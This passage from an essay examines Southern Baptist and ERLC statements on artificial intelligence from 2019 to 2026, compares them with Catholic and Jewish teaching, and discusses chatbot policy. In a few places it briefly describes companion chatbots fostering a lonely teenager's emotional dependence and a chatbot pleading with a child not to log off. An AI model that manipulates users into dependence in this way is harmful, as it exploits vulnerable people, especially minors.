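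Benek was also wrong if he meant that the ERLC had ignored job losses, because Article 7 says churches have a duty to help care for people who lose their jobs. Smeltzer reports a more accurate complaint from the data scientist Elias Kruger, who found that the article is rambling and does not address the problem directly. Benek does identify a difficulty in carrying out that duty. When a town's main employer replaces its staff, the local congregation has more people to help and less money to help them, and Article 7 contains no plan for that.

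### Sin, a positive vision and Thacker's reply

Parker, who signed the statement, praised it for "staying in its lane" but called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI development. Article 2 acknowledges the Fall, the Christian doctrine that human nature is corrupt, in half a sentence. Thacker said at the launch that the Bible never condemns a tool as evil and that people are "evil and sinful and broken". The articles apply this idea mainly to people who misuse AI. They contain much less about how greed or pride might lead a company to release a system before it was safe, though evangelical theology is well equipped to discuss it.

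Parker also wanted a more positive vision of what society should aim for with AI. Smeltzer thought the statement was already hopeful, since it presents AI as a product of God-given creativity that can relieve suffering. Both views are fair, because the signers approve of good uses in general terms but do not say which disease researchers should try to cure first or what kind of work machines should take over.

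Thacker defended the statement's brevity and narrowness. He wrote that most of the critical feedback concerned issues the drafters had not addressed directly because they wanted a concise text that was "more timeless rather than tied to a specific cultural moment". He counted over 80 mentions in major media and had heard of professors who assigned the statement in courses on ethics and computer science.

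The statement's brevity explains why the signers left some subjects out, but it doesn't excuse the wording of the rule on consent, which one more word would have improved. Thacker's judgment that advanced general AI was "not pressing yet" now looks wrong. In his introduction to the Croatian edition, published less than four years later, Miroslav Balint-Feudvarski cites a public warning, signed by the head of OpenAI among others, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He still recommended the ERLC's articles as a framework for further thought, although they contain little about that risk.

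### Three Catholic documents

The Catholic texts most often compared with the ERLC's statement differ in authority. The Rome Call for AI Ethics came out of a February 2020 conference of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body. Its first signatories included executives of Microsoft and IBM, and Smeltzer notes that it is not an official statement of the Academy. Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025. *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. According to a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical carries the full weight of Catholic social teaching, unlike the 2025 document.

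| Document | Source of authority | Moral agency | Work | Lethal weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 statement | The Bible | Humans alone, whom God will judge | A part of God's plan; churches help people who lose jobs | Human "oversight or review" |
| Rome Call | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights | A person must answer for what a machine does | Education for technological change | Not covered |
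| *Antiqua et Nova* | Scripture, Church teaching and reason | Humans alone, because they have freedom and conscience | Technology should not increasingly replace human work | A warning against autonomous weapons |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* | The pope's teaching office | A firm line between persons and machines | Labour, slavery and social justice | A concern of the encyclical |

The choice of authority determined who could sign. Catholic theology holds that people can know the basic moral law by reason, without the Bible, so the Academy could build on the United Nations' 1948 declaration and invite technology companies to join. This broader basis also made the Rome Call vague. Smeltzer quotes the journalist Simon Chandler, who dismissed it as "a glorified PR stunt" with no timetable or projects behind it. She still judges it more practical than the ERLC's statement, mainly because of its proposals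 for education. Her judgment seems generous, since the ERLC's articles contain more definite prohibitions, such as the ban on giving AI governing authority.

Smeltzer also contrasts the Rome Call's repeated references to the planet with what she sees as the ERLC's lack of concern for the natural world. The *AI Evangelical Statement of Principles* does not use the words "planet" or "environment". It does mention a duty to steward creation, but never applies that duty to AI, for example to the energy that data centres consume.

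An encyclical has an authority among Catholics that no ERLC document has among Baptists, though Protestants may still find an encyclical persuasive. Christian Daily's *Read this before being tempted to dismiss the Pope's AI warning*, written by an evangelical, rejects the pope's teaching authority but urges other evangelicals to listen to him and weigh his letter by Scripture and natural law.

The documents largely agree on moral agency, though for different reasons. The Rome Call says that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does", which is close to Bartlett's reading of Article 3 and does not depend on Genesis. *Antiqua et Nova* argues, as the ERLC does not, that humans are moral agents because they can choose freely, follow their conscience and accept the consequences. This argument fits the case of the newborn baby, whom nobody blames, but because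 it rests on abilities, evidence about what machines can do could challenge it.

Some such evidence came up at the encyclical's launch at the Vatican. Hedges (2026), in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, notes that it was unusual for an outsider, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, to be there. Mind Matters (2026) quotes a scientist at the launch, probably Olah, on signs of introspection in AI and on internal states that work like joy or fear. He did not know what they meant but thought they deserved "ongoing discernment". Such states would not amount to freedom or a conscience, but a Catholic who argues from abilities has a reason to study them that the ERLC's signers lack. Leo himself shows no sign of changing his position. According to The Washington Stand, he condemns transhumanism and posthumanism for trying to erase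 the line between persons and machines.

The Catholic tradition has most to add on the subject of work. Leo XIV signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 letter in which Pope Leo XIII defended a just wage and workers' right to form associations, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). A Catholic worker whose employer brings in AI can therefore appeal to established teaching about what employers and the state owe him. Under Article 7, a Southern Baptist in the same position can expect help from his church but has no comparable claim on his employer.

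The documents differ more sharply over weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* expresses grave concern about weapons that can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, because machines lack the human capacity for moral judgment. That warning would clearly cover the unsupervised drone that fired on a truck, even if a panel reviewed the strike afterwards. The Washington Stand expects the new encyclical to increase pressure on legislators over such weapons.

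### A Jewish comparison

Jews share the ERLC's starting point, since Genesis is Jewish scripture, but a Jewish statement might take a different form. David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Judaism and technology, discussed that possibility with Thacker in an interview about the ERLC's text. Jewish law develops largely through particular cases, and its literature preserves rejected opinions.

Jewish law includes a case about an artificial person. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who returns him to dust when he cannot speak. Centuries later, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, considered whether such a being could count towards the ten men required for public prayer. He decided that it could not, partly because Zeira would not have destroyed a being that could be counted. His conclusion is consistent with the 2019 statement. But Ashkenazi reached it by reasoning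 about one creature that could not speak, so a later rabbi could ask whether the ruling covers a machine that can. Because the 2019 statement rules out moral agency for all future AI, it leaves the signers' successors no similar way to reopen the question.

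## The ERLC's work on AI after 2019

The ERLC has kept the twelve articles and reprinted them in full in 2025. Most of its later work on AI applies them, first to governments and then, after ChatGPT appeared, to the daily life of churches. One idea changed, and ERLC writers came to describe AI as something that shapes its users, whatever they intend.

### Thacker's writing and a letter to the president

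The day after the launch, Thacker wrote about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, in the Christianity Today article *Artificial Intelligence Favors the Powerful. But It Doesn’t Have To* (2019). He repeated reports from human rights groups that Chinese officials had detained over a million Uyghurs, made them renounce their faith, taken their DNA and tracked them with AI. He argued that Christians should defend them because every person bears God's image, whether or not that person becomes a Christian. He also made the then-common mistake of saying that China had a national system that scored each citizen's loyalty, when it had only local trials and blacklists.

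Thacker also disputed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI favours tyranny because it concentrates knowledge in a few hands. He replied that this will happen only if people allow it, and that social media had helped people in the West learn about the abuses. This does not quite answer Harari, because enough cameras and facial recognition let a dictator watch nearly all of his people, when informers would let him watch only some. He keeps that advantage no matter how many foreigners read about it. Thacker added that AI tools "lack a moral sense", but Harari's argument was about whom the tools help, and they can help a dictator without a moral sense.

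Thacker's book *The Age of AI* followed in March 2020. It argues at greater length much the same case as the 2019 articles, that Christians should start from what God made people to be and treat AI as a tool for loving God and neighbour. The book moves from the self and the family to medicine, work, war and privacy. In September 2021 Thacker announced a research project called the Digital Public Square, on how Christians should conduct themselves in a society where people argue online. *ERLC Urges President Biden to Allow Faith Leaders to Offer Input* (Quintanilla, 2021) lists a church resource kit on AI and two books among the project's plans.

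Moore left the ERLC for Christianity Today in 2021, and Brent Leatherwood, who had run the Tennessee Republican Party, became acting president. On 9 November 2021 Leatherwood wrote to President Biden about the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect that January to coordinate AI research across the federal government. He asked Biden to give religious leaders, including at least one evangelical, a voice on the committees that would carry out the work. Christianity Daily's *ERLC To Biden* lists the five bodies where he thought this mattered most: the National AI Initiative Office, the National AI Advisory Committee, the White House science office and the Departments of Defense and State. He argued that religious advisers would help protect free expression and religious liberty.

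According to press accounts, Leatherwood asked for seats but did not propose any particular rule. An evangelical adviser at the Pentagon could have pressed for a person to approve every drone strike or accepted a review afterwards, and Article 10 would have supported either position. The request seems to have achieved little. In June 2023, when Biden met technology leaders in San Francisco, Thacker was still urging the administration to include people of faith (Baptist Press, 2023).

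### The 2023 resolution

By then, Thacker could cite an SBC vote for a resolution on AI. Members of the SBC's resolutions committee had debated whether it was time for one, and their vice chair, Kristen Ferguson, told Baptist Press (2023) that the popularity of generative AI over the previous six months persuaded them. Thacker, the main drafter of the 2019 statement, advised the committee on the resolution.

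Southern Baptists send proposals to the Resolutions Committee in the months before each annual meeting. The committee has wide latitude in considering them and can also write its own resolutions (Wingfield, 2026, *SBC Resolutions Committee wades into hot topics*). Messengers may then amend, reject or adopt each one. They can also propose resolutions from the floor, but this is difficult, and two attempts in 2023 failed to win enough votes to be considered. The committee therefore largely controls what messengers vote on. Messengers adopted the committee's resolution on AI by an overwhelming majority in New Orleans in June 2023.

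The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* called on leaders in government, business and civic life to show "the utmost care and discernment" when they build, regulate or use AI. The messengers wanted human dignity to be central to any regulation. They asked users to be honest and never to deceive others for unjust gain or power, and they complained that companies often develop technology merely for profit and efficiency. None of this is a measure that a legislator could vote on. For instance, "utmost care" seems to favour a bill that would make companies test powerful AI models before release, but a senator who thought the companies were already careful enough could cite the same words to oppose it.

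Resolutions, like the ERLC's own statements, do not bind Southern Baptists. Richard Land, who worked with the committee for 25 years as the ERLC's president, wrote in The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions are still a "serious indicator" of the consensus.

The vote nevertheless allowed the ERLC to present a position on AI to Congress as the convention's own, because the messengers who endorsed it in New Orleans had been sent by their churches to vote. The signers of the 2019 statement had spoken only for themselves, and many were not Southern Baptists. Leatherwood, by then the agency's permanent president, said the resolution would become the cornerstone of its advocacy on AI, according to McWhorter (2023), in *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI*. But only about 12,800 messengers attended,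 roughly one for every thousand Southern Baptists, so their vote is poor evidence of what views, if any, the rest held on AI.

In a letter to members of Congress that summer, Leatherwood (2023) wrote that the resolution calls on policy makers to "proactively engage and shape these emerging technologies". But the sentence he quoted begins "We must", and "we" there means Southern Baptists, so he turned a duty the messengers had accepted for themselves into a demand on Congress. The messengers addressed government in a separate clause about care and discernment. Leatherwood enclosed *The Digital Public Square*, one of the two books from Thacker's project, and also recommended the 2019 articles.

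### AI-written sermons and a lonely teenager

The ERLC released its church guide on AI in September 2025, according to *ERLC warns against use of artificial intelligence to write sermons* (Foley, 2025). RaShan Frost, the agency's director of research, said in American Family News' *ERLC releases church guide on artificial intelligence* that AI had become practical enough for the ERLC to address specific issues in church life. The guide has six general principles and twelve scenarios in which a pastor must advise someone. The scenarios bring it closer than the 2019 articles to the Jewish practice of reasoning from particular cases.

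In the first scenario, a group of church planters (pastors who start new congregations) discuss sermons. Many have second jobs and little time to prepare. One uses AI to outline a Bible passage and find resources. Another knows a pastor who lightly edits AI-drafted sermons, and sees no problem with this because the pastor still preaches them himself.

The ERLC team answers that it is, broadly speaking, "unwise and unethical" to let AI replace the hard work of preparing to preach. AI makes mistakes, and its training may favour readings of the Bible that Baptists reject. The team's main reason, however, is its belief that God changes a pastor through his study of a text and that he should teach from that experience. AI is therefore best kept until after he has studied the passage himself. This allows him to check a finished draft with AI but discourages outlines like the first planter's.

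This argument is about how preparing a sermon changes the pastor, so better AI would not weaken it. It also counts against borrowing a sermon outline from a book or website, as pastors did long before ChatGPT, so the team's objection is really to borrowing, which AI only makes easier. The planters are still short of time. The team tells them to put teaching ahead of other duties, and in a later scenario it approves of AI for much administrative work. Together these are reasonable advice for a pastor with a second job, who could use software to prepare the rota and spend the evening studying the text.

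In the twelfth scenario, which is more serious, two parents find that their teenage son is withdrawing from people and relying on a chatbot to deal with loneliness. He has become emotionally attached to it, and his chat history includes conversations about sexuality and self-harm. Article 6 of the 2019 statement did not clearly cover such an attachment.

The team blames widespread loneliness and companies that design AI to imitate human companionship. It recommends honest conversation, shared access to the boy's devices, parental controls and professional help "as needed", with long-term support from the family and the church. It warns that parents cannot simply ban the chatbot, although a ban may sometimes be necessary. This is sensible, because taking away his only confidant would leave him lonelier. But the advice on self-harm is not urgent enough. A pastor is not trained to judge whether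 a child is in danger, so he should tell the parents to get a professional assessment at once, before anyone discusses screen time or youth groups.

### From neutral tools to tools that shape people

Both answers rest on a view of technology that the ERLC had not spelled out in 2019. The signers of the 2019 statement denied only that the *use* of AI is morally neutral, and Thacker's remark at the launch that the Bible condemns no tool fits that wording. Strode reported that Thacker thought it good to create such tools if people use them to glorify God and love their neighbours. On this account, the moral question is mostly about people's purposes.

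In 2023 the messengers went further, saying that people design tools with "distinct values and purposes in mind" and that the tools then shape how people understand God, humanity and the world. Two years later the ERLC team called AI "not a neutral tool" and extended the point to every technology. In their view, technology pushes people towards efficiency and convenience, and "we are discipled by our tools". In the scenario about a seminary student, they describe its effects as "ecological", meaning that it changes the whole of ministry rather than adding one more thing to it. The media critic Neil Postman made the same argument in almost the same terms in the 1990s.

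The later view is consistent with the earlier one. The ERLC has never suggested that a machine can be guilty, and the 2019 preamble already allowed that people can design tools in ways that dishonour God. The later view adds that a tool can change a person who uses it with good intentions. For example, a pastor might have AI answer his church members' emails so that he can visit the sick. The 2019 articles give little reason to object, since his purpose is good and the replies may be accurate. The 2025 team would ask whether he was learning to treat his members' messages as a backlog to clear, and whether the members knew that he had not written the replies.

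The claim that "no technology is neutral" is too broad to guide action, though. It applies equally to a live translation tool for migrants, which the team welcomes as a temporary help, and to a chatbot that replaces a boy's friends. The team distinguishes the two by asking whether AI supports human relationships or replaces them. That test is useful, and a reader could apply it without a general theory of technology.

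The shift matters for policy because, if a product's design changes the people who use it, governments have a reason to regulate the design as well as punish misuse. They could, for example, forbid a companion chatbot to plead with a child who wants to log off. The ERLC's policy work has not yet extended its guide's reasoning to regulating design.

### New presidents and the 2026 policy agenda

The guide came out while the agency was between leaders. Leatherwood had resigned in July 2025 (Barkley, 2026, *Evan Lenow named candidate for ERLC presidency*), and Gary Hollingsworth became interim president on 1 October. The trustees unanimously elected Evan Lenow the following April, and he took over on 1 June 2026, as Arkansas Baptist News' *Dr. Evan Lenow Elected to Serve as ERLC President* (2026) had announced. Lenow, an ethicist, had been an ERLC research fellow since 2012.

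These changes had little visible effect on the agency's approach to AI, probably because Thacker and the research staff did most of the work on it. Lenow may change how the agency divides its attention between churches and Congress. He told the ERLC (2026) podcast that the agency exists primarily to equip churches and is not the SBC's lobbying firm, though it would continue to advocate on public policy. He did not mention AI when Frost asked about his priorities.

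The agency had already published its federal agenda for the year under Hollingsworth. One item in Arkansas Baptist News' *ERLC issues 2026 public policy agenda* reads "Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity". In the accompanying brief, the ERLC quotes the 2023 resolution and the 2019 statement, then supports "ongoing efforts" to shape AI for human flourishing. Few members of Congress would disagree with this position, and the ERLC does not name a bill or say how it wants them to vote.

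The agency takes much more definite positions on some other issues. The same agenda includes protecting the Hyde Amendment, which bars most federal funding for abortion. To protect children online, the ERLC backs the Eyes on the Board Act, which would require schools to block social media to receive certain federal funds. It also supports the SCREEN Act as part of a campaign to keep children from pornography.

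Chatbots are the obvious gap in the ERLC's work on AI. On 30 April 2026 the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) announced a House version of the bipartisan GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies that let minors use companions that produce sexual content. The boy in the ERLC's twelfth scenario is the kind of child the sponsors want to protect, but the ERLC does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Its brief on AI does not mention chatbots or one of the main disputes in American AI policy, whether federal law should override state AI laws.

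### The Brentwood Statement and the Alabama resolution

Southern Baptists returned to AI several times in 2026. On 1 June the SBC's resolutions committee released proposals that included a new one on AI, according to Baptist Press' *SBC resolutions committee releases topics for 2026 annual meeting* (2026). A week later Lifeway Christian Resources, the SBC's publishing agency, released a statement on AI in ministry.

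Lifeway had gathered pastors, professors and representatives of the SBC's agencies at its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, on 10 April to work on the text. The ERLC contributed mainly through Thacker, who directs its Research Institute and was again the principal drafter. Lifeway also thanked Lenow for his support. *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry* (Waggoner, 2026) reports a Lifeway survey that explains the demand for guidance. Ten per cent of American Protestant pastors said they used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it, while 38% were avoiding or ignoring it. Among churchgoers, 61% were concerned about its influence on Christianity.

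Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) keeps the new line on neutrality and covers much of the same ground as the ERLC's guide. Its clearest addition is that ministers should discuss openly, with fellow leaders and the whole church, "any use of AI" in their work. The pastor who preached AI-drafted sermons would have to tell his congregation, and the prospect might well make him stop. Read literally, the rule would also cover spellcheckers, so churches will need to decide which uses are worth disclosing.

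The drafters also wrote that AI tools are not "moral subjects" and cannot experience salvation. Moore once asked his students whether a church could baptise a robot. The drafters' position would rule that out, but it may not settle the case of a cyborg. Messengers did not vote on this text or on the 2019 statement.

The Alabama Baptist State Convention made the most specific request to government, in a resolution on AI that its messengers adopted in Trussville on 17–18 November 2026. Yaffee (2026) quotes the resolution at length in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*. Unlike the 2019 signers and the SBC's 2023 messengers, the Alabama messengers defined AI, but their definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. They affirmed that AI is neither a competitor to God nor a replacement for human relationships and responsibility.

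They then praised Alabama's governor, attorney general and legislature for protecting minors and vulnerable people, and urged officials to consult Baptist pastors, parents and theologians. Leatherwood had made a similar request to Biden five years earlier. The praise suggests that they want states to keep a role in governing AI, though Yaffee does not quote them on whether federal law should override state law.

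They also asked elected leaders to ensure that AI development does not outpace people's ability to "understand, test, and govern these systems". The 2019 signers had asked for human oversight in particular fields, but not for limits on how fast companies build AI. The Alabama request would give a legislator a reason to delay a powerful model that nobody had tested properly. The passages Yaffee quotes leave open who should decide that a model is ready, and whether its developer must stop work in the meantime.
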